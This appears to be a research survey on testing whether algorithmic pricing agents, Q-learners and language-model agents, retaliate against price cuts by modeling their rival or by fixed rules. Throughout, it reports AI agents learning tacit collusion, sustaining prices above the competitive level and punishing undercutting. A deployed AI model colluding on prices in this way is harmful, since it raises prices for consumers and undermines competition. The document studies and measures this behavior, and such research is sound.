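# Behavioral tests for telling opponent-modeling from conditioned retaliation in pricing agents

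## The pricing game, learned price wars and the agents that play it

A pricing algorithm is a program that sets a firm's prices and revises them as sales and rivals' prices change. Older programs follow rules that people wrote, while newer ones learn by trial and error or use a language model to choose prices from market data. In simulated markets, two such programs often end up charging well above the competitive level, and when one cuts its price, the other often does too. Economists consider this retaliation especially important because a cartel lasts only if a member that undercuts the others ends up worse off.

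A program that retaliates may be using conditioned retaliation, which is only a fixed link between a low rival price and a low price of its own. Or it may be using opponent-modeling, in which it forecasts how this particular rival will respond to each price it could charge, revises the forecast when the rival behaves differently, and cuts its price because it predicts a better outcome. The two can produce the same prices as long as nothing disturbs the market, so telling them apart takes experiments, most of which use one small simulated market.

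### The standard market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up the version that later studies reuse. Two firms sell similar products. In each period both post a price at the same moment, customers divide themselves between the two products and buying nothing, and each firm collects its profit. Then the next period begins, and the game has no last period. The share of customers who buy from firm $i$ is

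$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + 1}$$

Economists call this logit demand. Here $a = 2$ is the quality of each product, and the 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. The parameter $\mu = 0.25$ measures how different the products seem to customers. As $\mu$ approaches zero, the cheaper product takes the whole market. Each unit costs $c = 1$ to supply, so a firm earns $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$ per period. The pricing programs start without any of this information.

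The two benchmarks are the Nash price, at which neither firm gains by changing its own price in a single period, and the monopoly price, the common price that maximizes the firms' joint profit. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives a Nash price of 1.473, with a profit of 0.223 for each firm, and a monopoly price of 1.925, with a profit of 0.338, or 51 percent more. Firms in the standard setup choose from 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43, just below the Nash price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price.

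In any period when both firms charge the monopoly price, either firm could maximize its profit for that period by cutting its price to 1.66, the best response that *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses as a benchmark. By the demand formula, it would then earn about 0.412 instead of 0.338, and its rival's profit would fall to about 0.201, less than either firm earns under open competition.

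Researchers use two indices to compare outcomes with the Nash and monopoly benchmarks. The price index is the average price minus the Nash price, divided by the gap between the monopoly and Nash prices. The profit index is the same calculation with profits. Both are 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome, but they can differ elsewhere. Tran and Yu ran a pair of agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, that had a price index of 1.86 and a profit index of −0.21. The agents priced so far above the monopoly level that they earned less than they would have at the competitive outcome.

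### What keeps a high price in place

Whether undercutting is profitable depends on how much a firm values future profit. The discount factor, $\delta$, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Profit two periods away has weight $\delta^2$. Most studies of the standard market set $\delta$ at 0.95. At that value, earning the monopoly profit every period forever is worth 0.3375/(1 − 0.95) = 6.75 today, and earning the Nash profit forever is worth 4.46.

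Repeated-game theory offers several ways to make a price cut unprofitable. The harshest is the grim trigger, in which firms charge the high price until one undercuts, then charge the Nash price forever. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) traces it to James Friedman's 1971 work. Under this strategy, a cut from the monopoly price gains 0.074 once and forfeits 0.115 in every later period, a discounted loss of about 2.2. A much shorter price war is enough to deter the cut. A single period at the Nash price, followed by a return to the monopoly price, costs the cheater 0.109, which is more than the 0.074 gain. Patient firms can therefore return to the monopoly price soon after a cut and still deter cheating, but a firm that gave the future little weight would cut its price despite any threat.

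Tit-for-tat is an even simpler rule, under which a firm posts whatever price its rival posted in the previous period. If the cheater cuts to 1.66 and then returns to the monopoly price, it earns 0.201 in the one period when its rival charges 1.66, and the cut leaves it worse off overall. The rule does not refer to punishment or the future. Tran and Yu accordingly count any response as enforcement, whatever rule produces it, if it goes beyond what a firm concerned only with current profit would do and makes the price cut unprofitable. An agent can enforce in this sense without predicting anything.

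High prices do not show that anyone is enforcing them. Two firms may both charge 1.80 because a cut would start a price war, or because neither has learned that a cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which learning programs chose quantities instead of prices. The programs held back output, which kept prices up, and did so even more strongly when they had no memory and no concern for the future, so punishment could not have been the reason. Tran and Yu give a clearer example with two pairs of small language models that they trained in different ways. Both pairs charge twice their cost in nearly every period and earn about one and a half times the Nash profit, and their price records are practically the same. But when one model is forced to cut its price, the rival matches the cut in one pair and does nothing in the other.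 Prices that fall together are also weak evidence of enforcement, since a firm that only maximizes current profit also follows a rival's cut part of the way.

### Q-learning

Much of the evidence on learned price wars comes from Q-learning, a trial-and-error method from 1989. The agent keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it could charge. In the standard setup, a situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged last period, so 15 possible prices give 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 entries. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's running estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing the highest-rated price from then on.

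After each period the agent revises one entry, the one it has just used:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned and $s'$ is the situation the agent is now in. The learning rate $\alpha$, often 0.15, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new evidence.

An example with invented table values shows how a price war can change an agent's choices. Both firms are at the monopoly price, and the agent's table has 6.75 for holding that price and 6.90 for cutting to 1.66. The agent cuts and earns 0.412. In the situation that follows, the rival tends to price low, and the agent's best entry is only 6.20. The new estimate for cutting is therefore 0.412 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.30, which lowers the entry for cutting from 6.90 to 6.81. A second such experience lowers it to 6.73, below the 6.75 for holding the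 price, so the agent stops cutting.

The Q-learning update rule has no term for the rival. The rival's reaction enters only through the situation that comes next, so the table can come to reflect the profit lost to retaliation without any forecast of who will retaliate or why. Calvano and colleagues note that computer scientists call this independent learning, and that the alternative, joint learning, tries to predict what other players will do but remains largely unsettled. Q-learners are therefore built in a way that rules out opponent-modeling. This makes them a valuable reference case, because any strategic-looking behavior they show can be produced without predicting what a rival will do.

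To fill the table, the agent must try prices that look bad. It picks a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, where $t$ counts periods and $\beta$ is a small number such as 0.000004. After 100,000 periods it still experiments about two-thirds of the time, and after a million about 2 percent of the time. Calvano and colleagues stopped a session when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods, which took from about 400,000 periods to several million. By then, the average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the learning settings they tried. At the settings they studied most closely, about a third of the sessions ended in a repeating cycle of prices rather than a constant price.

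Experimenters usually test the agents after switching off learning and random exploration. Each agent then follows a frozen policy, a table that assigns one price to each of the 225 situations. The table is large enough to hold a punishment strategy, so its size doesn't explain why a trained agent might lack one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote a forgiving rule and a grim trigger by hand in the same format. In the grim trigger, the agent keeps punishing because its own low price from last period indicates that punishment is under way.

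Q-learning needs far more experience than newer methods. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) found that soft actor-critic algorithms, which choose from a continuous range of prices, can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. But learned punishments made one-period price cuts unprofitable in only 36 percent of the simulations.

### Language-model pricing agents

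Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, kept the market but replaced the table with a language model. Each period is a separate call to the model, which retains nothing from the previous call, so the agent gets all its information about the market from the prompt. The prompt opens with the goal of maximizing long-run profit. It then gives the unit cost, a price ceiling meant to discourage absurd prices, and a history of up to 100 periods that covers both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit. It ends with the plans and insights that the model wrote for itself in the previous period. The model replies with an explanation, new plans and insights, and a price.

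The instructions do not mention retaliation or price wars, or disclose that the rival is also a program. Even so, pairs of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 settled above the Nash price within 300 periods. Prices were higher when the prompt repeated the profit goal than when it mentioned that the cheaper seller usually sells more. Fish and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2 and the profit-goal prompt, and the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79.

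*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a shift from task-specific reinforcement learning to pretrained agents with plans and memory in ordinary language. These agents don't need a million periods of practice, but they bring habits from elsewhere. When Tran and Yu multiplied every price and cost by ten for seven agents built on open models, the price index changed for six of them, even though the rescaling leaves the economics unchanged and a Nash price is still a Nash price. These agents used a leaner design, with 30 periods of history and a note of at most 60 words.

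Some experimenters also train the language model on the game itself. Tran and Yu used group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning. The model plays a group of eight sessions, each 16 periods long. The method credits each price with that period's profit plus the discounted profit of later periods, then adjusts the model to make prices with above-average credit for the group more likely. The credit includes the effects of the rival's later reactions when the discount factor is 0.9, but not when it is 0. Like Q-learning, the procedure rewards profit and does not require a forecast, although a language model, unlike a table, might still form one.

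What the model learns depends heavily on its training partner. Against copies of itself, the smallest model (Qwen3-0.6B) learned to charge a fixed markup of about half a unit over cost, close to the Nash price. Against a scripted rival that played tit-for-tat, it learned to keep its price high. A second scripted rival normally charged the monopoly price, but from the third period on it undercut that price by 10 to 25 percent about half the time. The agent could stop the undercutting for ten periods by responding with a costly price war, but it never adopted that strategy and learned to copy the rival's last price instead. The two look-alike pairs described earlier came from training against these two scripted rivals, and the pair that matches price cuts trained against the second.

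A language model's notes can resemble either kind of retaliation. In Tran and Yu's replication of the earlier experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote a plan to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)" if the competitor cuts its price. Read literally, that is a fixed rule, much like a row of a Q-table. Another agent's plan includes a purpose, to preserve a stable price of 1.81. Neither plan shows how the model chooses its next price, because the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that drive its choice.

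### The price war and the question it raises

The behavior in dispute is easy to produce. Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learners settle, then overrode one agent's price with a lower one for a single period (a forced deviation). In the next period the other agent cuts its price too. Where both had settled at 1.78, it drops to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the original cut. The first agent, now following its own policy again, also prices low. Both prices climb back over the following periods, and in most cases the price war ends after five to seven periods. Grim triggers never appeared because agents constantly undercut each other at random while they are still experimenting, and a pair that punished every cut permanently would be stuck at low prices.

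Calvano and colleagues read this drop and return in prices as punishment, but den Boer and colleagues object that strategies with no collusive content can generate the same pattern. The disagreement is sharpest over the agent that made the cut. When it regains control, it prices low even though the last price it saw from its rival was high. Calvano and colleagues write that it "is anticipating the punishment". This is fair in one sense, since the low price suits what is about to happen, but the agent makes no forecast. It is a frozen table, and it looks up the row for "my price was low, the rival's was high", where training left a low price.

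A language model in the same position might do the equivalent of a lookup, or it might work out what this rival will do next and what its own price cut would change. Similarly, the agent that retaliates might predict how its retaliation will affect the rival and cut its price to get that effect, or it might only react to a low price.

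## What opponent-modeling and conditioned retaliation each predict

Suppose two firms have each been charging 1.81. One drops to 1.63, and in the next period the other drops too. At least four mechanisms could produce that second cut. They differ in the information the agent uses to set its price, so it helps to write each one as a function of that information. Below, $p_t$ is the agent's own price in period $t$ and $r_t$ is its rival's.

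### Four mechanisms behind one price cut

The least strategic of the four is drift. Each firm simply follows its frozen policy, $f$ or $g$:

$$p_t = f(p_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = g(r_{t-1}, p_{t-1})$$

Together, the two policies map each pair of prices to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 pairs, so prices must eventually revisit one, and from then on they repeat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso base their account of learned price wars on this fact. The basin of attraction of a resting price is the set of pairs from which prices return to it. If the basin covers all 225 pairs, prices return after any disturbance, whether it hurt the rival or helped it. The low prices along the way come from the values that training left in those rows of the table, and need not be related to the rival's low price.

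Current-profit maximization uses different inputs:

$$p_t = \arg\max_p\,(p-1)\,q(p,\hat r_t)$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is the price the firm expects its rival to charge this period, which in the simplest case is the rival's price last period. By the demand formula, a firm that expects 1.81 charges 1.62, and one that expects 1.63 charges 1.54. When the expected price falls by 0.18, the firm therefore cuts its own price by about 0.43 times as much. Tran and Yu put this ratio, the best-response baseline, between 0.29 and 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. A firm that set prices this way would not have been charging 1.81 before the cut, so the baseline is useful mainly for comparison with other agents' responses. The formula includes neither the discount factor nor any record of how the rival has reacted to the firm's own prices.

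In conditioned retaliation, the agent applies a fixed rule $p_t = h(r_{t-1})$ that gives a low price when the rival's last price was low. A threshold rule charges one punishing price whenever the rival has priced below some level. Tit-for-tat copies the rival's last price, $h(r) = r$, so it matches cuts one for one. Some versions also use the agent's own last price, as the hand-written grim trigger does. A retaliation rule is therefore also a frozen policy, but it differs from drift because the agent's low prices line up with low rival prices across many rows of the table, not just along one path.

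An agent that plans with an opponent model needs two functions. A model $m$ takes the history of play $H_t$ and forecasts the rival's prices under each course of action that the agent might follow. A planning step then compares those courses by their expected discounted profit,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \delta^k\, \pi(p_{t+k}, r_{t+k}) \;\middle|\; m(H_t)\right]$$

and the agent charges the first price of the best one. In this case a low rival price has no direct link to a low own price. It matters only because it changes the forecast, and the same low price could lead to a war against one rival and to no reaction against another.

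### Having a model of the rival and choosing by it

Computer scientists use "opponent model" loosely. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model as any function from part of the interaction history to a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goals or its class of behavior. The methods it surveys differ greatly in what they would let a pricing agent foresee.

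The oldest form of opponent modeling is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player predicts the other's next move from how often it has made each move in the past. A pricing agent might record that its rival charged 1.81 in 80 of the last 100 periods and 1.63 in the other 20. This is a real opponent model, but its forecast doesn't depend on what the agent charges, so it cannot predict that a price cut would start a price war. An agent that uses it still maximizes only current profit, though with a better forecast of its rival's price.

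The agent can detect retaliation only if it conditions the frequencies of the rival's prices on its own price. It might then record that the rival charged less than 1.70 in nine of the ten periods that followed one of the agent's own price cuts, and in almost no others. Albrecht and Stone explain that such a model predicts unreliably if it conditions on too little of the history and learns slowly if it conditions on too much.

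Type-based reasoning avoids some of that learning. The agent starts with a short list of possible rivals, such as one that copies prices and one that never changes its price, and updates the probability of each as it observes the actual rival's prices. It can adapt within a few periods if the list includes the rival's true type, but otherwise its forecasts can be wrong, and the probabilities won't show that the true type is missing. More elaborate models infer what the other agent is trying to maximize, or simulate how it reasons about the modeling agent.

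An agent can have a model of its rival without using that model to choose prices. Albrecht and Stone give the example of a tutoring program that models a chess player to point out weaknesses in the player's game. A language-model pricing agent could likewise write an accurate forecast of its rival's reaction in its notes and then just match the rival's last price. Asking an agent to predict its rival can therefore show that it has a model, but not that it uses the model to set prices.

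An agent may also fall between the two, classifying its rival as aggressive and then applying a ready-made strategy that works against aggressive rivals. It would change its behavior if the rival changed class, but it would not work out a new response to a price cut of unusual size or to a change in the value of future profit.

### Behavior shaped by consequences and behavior chosen for them

A trained Q-learner is sensitive to consequences in the sense that past profits shaped its table. But each entry mixes together everything that used to follow a price, and no part of it represents a specific response, such as the rival returning to a price of 1.81. The agent therefore has no representation of how its next price cut will affect the rival.

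Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, connect this distinction to an old dispute in psychology. One school held that a rat learning a maze acquires links between stimuli and responses. Edward Tolman argued that it learns a map, which it can consult when the goal changes. The first view corresponds to what is now called model-free control, which stores the long-run value of actions. Tolman's view corresponds to model-based control, which searches forward through possible actions and outcomes. Q-learning is model-free. Its updates can seem forward-looking because they use an estimate of the next situation's value, but Dolan and Dayan call this kind of control "fundamentally retrospective" because only new experience can change the stored values.

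Two experiments, both associated with the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, distinguish goal-directed from habitual control. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes typical versions. In outcome devaluation, an animal learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The experimenter then lets it eat one of the foods until it is full, and offers the lever and chain again. A goal-directed animal works less for the food it no longer wants, while a habitual one keeps working as before. The experimenter gives no food during this test, so the animal can't learn from it that one of the actions now leads to a food it doesn't want.

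In contingency degradation, the food keeps its value but begins to arrive whether or not the animal presses the lever. A goal-directed animal then presses less because pressing no longer achieves anything.

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson turned these tests into a standard of evidence in 1990. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behavior, summarizes the standard as requiring evidence that the agent knows how its action relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion). Neither criterion requires language or awareness. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) counts implicit states as belief-like if they track what is probable and as desire-like if they track what is valuable. By that standard, a numerical estimate inside a pricing program could qualify, but fluency alone would not be enough for a written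 explanation to do so.

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson illustrate how behavior that looks sensible can stop making sense when conditions change. A pigeon has learned that a small light signals food, and it pecks at the light. The experimenter now withholds the food whenever the bird pecks. The light stops signaling food, so the pecking dies out. Food then follows the light again, and the pecking returns. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, which makes no sense for an animal that knows what its pecks do. Nothing in the bird's behavior before the change would have revealed the problem. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that the only way to tell whether an animal acts on knowledge of its behavior's effects is to examine the behavior in situations that differ from the usual ones. They had in mind evolution, which makes unthinking behavior look rational in its normal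 setting, but training does the same for a pricing agent.

The animal tests carry over to pricing fairly directly. If an agent retaliates for a purpose, the action is its low price and the outcome is the rival's return to a high price, with the profit that follows. Lowering the discount factor devalues that outcome, and pairing the agent with a rival whose price does not depend on the agent's removes the contingency. Freezing a Q-table prevents relearning, as testing an animal without rewards does, but changing the discount factor then has no effect because the factor appears only in the update rule. A language-model agent's weights also stay fixed during the test, but the history in its prompt keeps growing, so it could revise a forecast without further training.

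Failing such a test does not necessarily show that an agent acts from habit. Rats that had learned to work for sugar solution while hungry changed their behavior when thirsty only if they had already tasted the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who did not know this would have wrongly concluded that rats without that experience were indifferent to the outcome. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a weak devaluation also makes goal-directed actions look like habits. A language model that reads "the discount factor is now 0.5" and keeps retaliating may not have connected the number with what its future profits are worth.

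### Genuine and spurious collusion

Economists make a different distinction about the same behavior. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices genuinely collusive when a reward-punishment scheme sustains them, and spuriously collusive when the algorithms are only missing chances to earn more.

Their clearest spurious case uses learners with no memory, which cannot react to their rivals' past prices. All customers buy from the cheaper firm, each unit costs 1, and customers will pay up to 2. If the learners experiment at random, they settle at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. If they start with estimates of each price's payoff that are far too high, and leave a price only when its results fall short, they settle well above cost. As in Waltman and Kaymak's simulation, punishment cannot explain these high prices.

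In the genuine case, the algorithms are supposed to "anticipate retaliatory responses by rivals", which again means only that they have stored a low value for price cuts. The wording could be mistaken for a description of opponent-modeling, but the same paper describes the algorithms as lacking an analytical grasp of their situation.

The two distinctions are therefore independent. Two copying rules that start at a high price can make undercutting unprofitable, which is genuine collusion even though neither rule forecasts anything. An agent can also forecast without genuinely colluding if its opponent model is wrong. For example, it may keep its price high because it predicts that its rival would answer a cut with a long price war, when the rival would in fact do nothing. The agent is then passing up profit, and no one is enforcing the high price. With a correct model it would undercut, so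 opponent-modeling does not imply high prices either.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso apply a stricter standard for punishment, drawn from repeated-game theory. A scheme must respond to departures from a prescribed path so as to make them unprofitable, and carrying out the threat must be optimal given the scheme. Meeting both conditions doesn't show how an agent arrives at its price, because patient firms can meet them with a grim trigger, which needs only a lookup table. For a regulator who wants to know whether high prices will survive an attempt to undercut them, enforcement may be all that matters. Whether the agent forecasts its rival matters more for predicting how it will act against a new one.

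### A threshold rule and a planner

Two hypothetical agents in the standard market illustrate how the behavioral difference between opponent-modeling and conditioned retaliation can disappear completely. Both normally charge the monopoly price of 1.925. Their rival sometimes drops its price to 1.66 and stays there until the agent it faces charges 1.20, then returns to 1.925.

The first agent follows a threshold rule, charging 1.20 if the rival's last price was below 1.80 and 1.925 otherwise. The second is a planner that chooses between two responses to a price cut by its rival. It can fight by charging 1.20 for two periods and then returning to 1.925, or it can accept the rival's lower price, charge its best response of 1.55 and earn 0.304 per period.

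The planner keeps an estimate $\theta$ of the probability that fighting will bring the rival back. With $s$ successes in $n$ attempts,

$$\theta = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

so it starts at one half. For simplicity, the planner treats its current estimate as correct and any return to the monopoly price as permanent. Each period at 1.20 against 1.66 earns 0.167, well short of the 0.304 from accepting. If the war works, the agent later gains 0.034 per period, because the monopoly profit is 0.338. At a discount factor of 0.95, a successful war is worth 0.35 on balance and a failed one loses 0.27. The planner fights if

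$$0.35\,\theta > 0.27\,(1-\theta)$$

which holds when $\theta$ is above about 0.43.

Every price war against this rival succeeds, so the planner's estimate of the chance of success rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 over the first three cuts, and it fights each time. The threshold rule also charges 1.20 for exactly two periods, because the rival's price is still low at the end of the first. The two agents post the same price in every period, so no amount of data from this market could tell them apart.

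Against a rival that charges 1.66 forever, the threshold rule charges 1.20 forever and earns little more than half of what it could. The planner's estimate falls after each failed war, from 0.80 to 0.67, 0.57, 0.50, 0.44 and finally 0.40, at which point it stops fighting and charges 1.55. Until then, for five wars or ten periods, it is indistinguishable from the threshold rule. After 20 earlier successes, it would take 27 failures to stop. A planner that considered only two types of rival, one that always comes back and one that never does, would stop after a single failed war. How long an agent persists thus depends on the kind of model it has and on its past, so a short test could mistake a well-informed planner for a conditioned retaliator.

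Other changes distinguish the agents immediately. If the discount factor falls to 0.80, even a war that is certain to succeed loses 0.13, and the planner stops fighting at once. A reduction to 0.93 would not change its decision after three successes, much like a weak devaluation.

The threshold rule and the planner also respond differently if the rival cuts its price to 1.75 instead of 1.66. The threshold rule fights as before. The planner calculates that it can undercut a rival that stays at 1.75 and earn 0.343 per period, slightly more than the monopoly profit, so it has no reason to fight.

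Erasing the three successes from the record of past wars returns $\theta$ to one half, which is still high enough for the planner to fight. Replacing them with three failures lowers $\theta$ to 1/5, and the planner accepts the cut. Neither edit affects the threshold rule.

The punishing price in this example is deliberately severe. Retaliation that sacrifices little profit makes a poor test, because an agent that plans has almost no reason to stop. At the Nash price of 1.473, the agent would earn only 0.007 less per period than by accepting the cut, so the planner would retaliate even if it gave retaliation a 3 percent chance of success.

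### Predictions for each test

The table shows what each mechanism predicts when the experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. The experimenter freezes the policies, but any agent that uses a history still receives it.

| Change | Drift | Current-profit maximization | Conditioned retaliation | Planning with an opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force the rival to cut its price for one period | Prices wander back to a resting point; the drop need not match the cut | Follows the cut by 0.29–0.44 per unit | Copies the cut or drops to a set punishing price | Retaliates only if it forecasts a gain from doing so |
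| Force the rival to raise its price for one period | May drop just as it does after a cut | Raises its price part of the way | A copying rule follows the rise; a threshold rule does nothing | Starts no war unless it forecasts a gain from one |
| Substitute a rival with a constant low price | Settles wherever the table leads | Charges its best response from the next period on | Retaliates for as long as the price stays low | Retaliates at first if it expects success, then moves to its best response |
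| Make the cut an unfamiliar size or length | Erratic, since training rarely reached those rows | Moves smoothly along its best-response curve | Applies the same rule, whether or not it still pays | Adjusts to what this particular cut costs and what a response would achieve |
| Lower the discount factor | No change without retraining | No change | No change without retraining | Drops costly retaliation at once, if it knows the new value |
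| Rewrite older records of the rival's reactions, leaving last period's prices alone | No change | No change if it expects last period's price again | No change | Changes its response if the edit changes its forecast |

Different kinds of agent can behave the same way in some tests, so the result of a single test can mislead. Against a constant low price, a planner and a current-profit maximizer end up charging the same price but reach it by different paths. After a forced price cut, a copying rule and a planner that has found matching worthwhile may both match the cut in full. A planner may also ignore a one-period cut that it does not expect to recur, and so appear less strategic than a copying rule.

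The predictions for conditioned retaliation hold for rules that use only the few inputs listed earlier. A large enough rule could also use the discount factor and the whole history, and give the same answer as a planner in every case. This is a practical concern with language models, because their training text contains plenty of advice about price wars, including when not to start one.

An agent's behavior may also fall between the two predictions. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which people made a first choice that usually led to one situation and occasionally to another, then a second choice that might be rewarded. When a reward followed an unusual transition, a model-free learner would repeat its first choice, while a planner would tend to switch to the option that normally leads to the rewarded situation. A mixture of the two fitted people's behavior best, and the balance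 varied widely from person to person. A demanding second task pushed people strongly toward the model-free pattern.

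## Forcing a price cut and ruling out simpler causes of the response

Most claims that pricing agents learn to retaliate rest on experiments that force an agent to cut its price. The results nearly always look like punishment, but mechanisms other than punishment can produce parts of the same result, so these experiments need controls that show what those mechanisms would do on their own.

### Overriding one price for one period

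The experimenter lets two trained agents play until their prices settle, then freezes both policies. In the next period (period 1), the experimenter replaces one agent's price with a lower one, usually the price that maximizes that agent's profit for the period. The agents set prices simultaneously, so the rival still posts its usual price in period 1 and can first respond in period 2. From then on, both agents follow their own policies again, and the experimenter records both prices until they settle. Finally, the experimenter compares the discounted profit of the agent that cut its price with what it would have earned without the cut.

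Calvano and colleagues ran the experiment on 1,000 pairs of Q-learners. The forced cut set off a price war that usually ended within five to seven periods. This made the cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, typically costing the agent 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the forced price cut on 1,024 of their own pairs of agents. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of them, and 1,006 returned to the same resting price or cycle, after 4.7 periods on average. The cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. On average, the agent that cut its price earned an extra 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards.

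The two teams therefore agree on what happens. They disagree about whether the drop, the return and the loss are evidence of punishment.

### How far a current-profit maximizer would follow

A current-profit maximizer follows a rival's cut part of the way because it now has fewer customers, so a lower price costs it less in revenue from those it would have kept anyway. The demand formula gives the size of this effect. If a firm raises its price slightly, it earns more from each of its $q$ customers, but it loses customers at a rate of $q(1-q)/\mu$ per unit of the increase, each worth $p-1$. At the most profitable price the two effects cancel:

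$$q = (p-1)\,\frac{q(1-q)}{\mu}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad (p-1)(1-q) = \mu = 0.25$$

The solution is about 1.66 when the rival charges the monopoly price of 1.925, since the firm then serves 62 percent of customers and 0.66 × 0.38 is 0.25. When the rival charges 1.473, the solution is also 1.473, which makes it the Nash price. A drop of 0.452 in the rival's price, from 1.925 to 1.473, therefore lowers the best response by 0.189, or about 0.42 per unit. The effect weakens above the monopoly price and is only 0.07 per unit at a price index of 2.4, so Tran and Yu calculate the baseline separately from each session's final prices.

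Q-learners respond to a price cut much more strongly than the baseline implies. At a resting price of 1.78, the most profitable one-period cut is to about 1.60, and the baseline implies that the rival would lower its price by 0.075. In Calvano and colleagues' sessions, the rival lowered it by about 0.24. Tran and Yu trained 100 pairs of Q-learners in the same way and measured a response of 1.30 per unit of price cut, with a margin of error of 0.11.

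The Q-learners charge about 1.55 after cuts to anywhere from 1.43 to 1.74, although the best response rises from 1.46 to 1.59 over that range. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that a Q-learner holds 1.78 out of habit and switches to the price that maximizes its current profit once something unusual happens. A cut to 1.60 alone can't rule out that explanation, because the best response to it is 1.53, almost exactly what the Q-learners charge. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also read the response to every rival price directly from each agent's table and compared it with the best-response curve. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two curves rise and fall together, averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84.

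The lost profit is weaker evidence than it seems, because at the Nash price every cut loses money even if the rival ignores it. Frick ran the same experiment on soft actor-critic agents at several stages of training. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash price, 41 percent of forced cuts were unprofitable. After 50,000 periods, when some agents had learned to punish, 36 percent were. Counting unprofitable cuts would have suggested more enforcement before the agents learned to punish than after.

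At higher prices, a rival that follows at the baseline rate can remove most of the gain from a price cut. Tran and Yu calculate the effect for a pair of agents resting at a price of 1.81. A 10 percent cut gains 0.18 of a period's Nash profit if the rival does not respond, and nothing if the rival follows as far as a current-profit maximizer would. It loses 0.24 if the rival matches the cut in full for one period. A rival that considers only current profit can therefore make undercutting unprofitable, so the size of its response is a better guide than the profit from the cut.

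### Forcing a price up

If the rival cuts its price to retaliate for undercutting, it should not do so after a price rise. To test this, the experimenter repeats the experiment but raises one agent's price instead of cutting it. Suppose both firms have settled at 1.78 and one raises its price to the monopoly level for one period. By the demand formula, its profit falls from 0.323 to 0.262 and its rival's rises to 0.395. The rival has lost nothing that would call for retaliation, and it has no need to deter another rise because the first was already unprofitable for the firm that made it.

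Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that aggressive price wars also follow price rises. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same. In 960 of their 1,024 pairs, when one agent was forced up to the monopoly price, its rival cut its own price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then climbed back as they do after a forced cut. Tran and Yu's Q-learners responded almost equally to cuts and rises, lowering their price by 1.27 per unit after a cut (in a second run of the test) and by 1.26 per unit after a rise.

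For most Q-learners, this rules out both threshold rules and copying rules. Some other agents do copy. For example, the small language model that Tran and Yu trained against an undercutting rival follows price increases as well as cuts when paired with itself.

Enforcement remains possible, because repeated-game theory allows strategies in which any departure from the usual prices starts a price war. For example, both firms could follow a rule that charges 1.78 if their prices matched last period and 1.54 otherwise. After a forced cut to 1.60, both charge 1.54 for one period, then return to 1.78 because their prices match again. The agent that cut gains 0.032 and then loses 0.069 after discounting, so the cut is unprofitable. A forced rise leads to the same sequence of prices.

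Neither firm predicts anything, but charging 1.54 during the price war is close to the best either could do because the other is charging 1.54 too. The rule extends a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift to more than two prices. Den Boer and colleagues found that with only two prices, Nash and monopoly, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium if firms are patient enough and experiment little enough. In their two-price simulations, 41 percent of Q-learning pairs converged to it.

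Epivent and Lambin also found that some pairs of agents settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and then penalize departures from them. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this happened when the available prices extended further below the Nash price, and the agents started price wars after moves up toward it. These price wars are harder to explain as serving the firms, because they help keep both firms earning less than they would under ordinary competition.

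### Returning from anywhere

Drift can also produce the climb back to the old price, which can look like cooperation resuming after a punishment. This happens if the basin of attraction covers the whole table, meaning that every situation leads to the same resting price or cycle. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed each pair's policies forward from all 225 situations and found that this was true of 914 of 1,024 pairs (89 percent).

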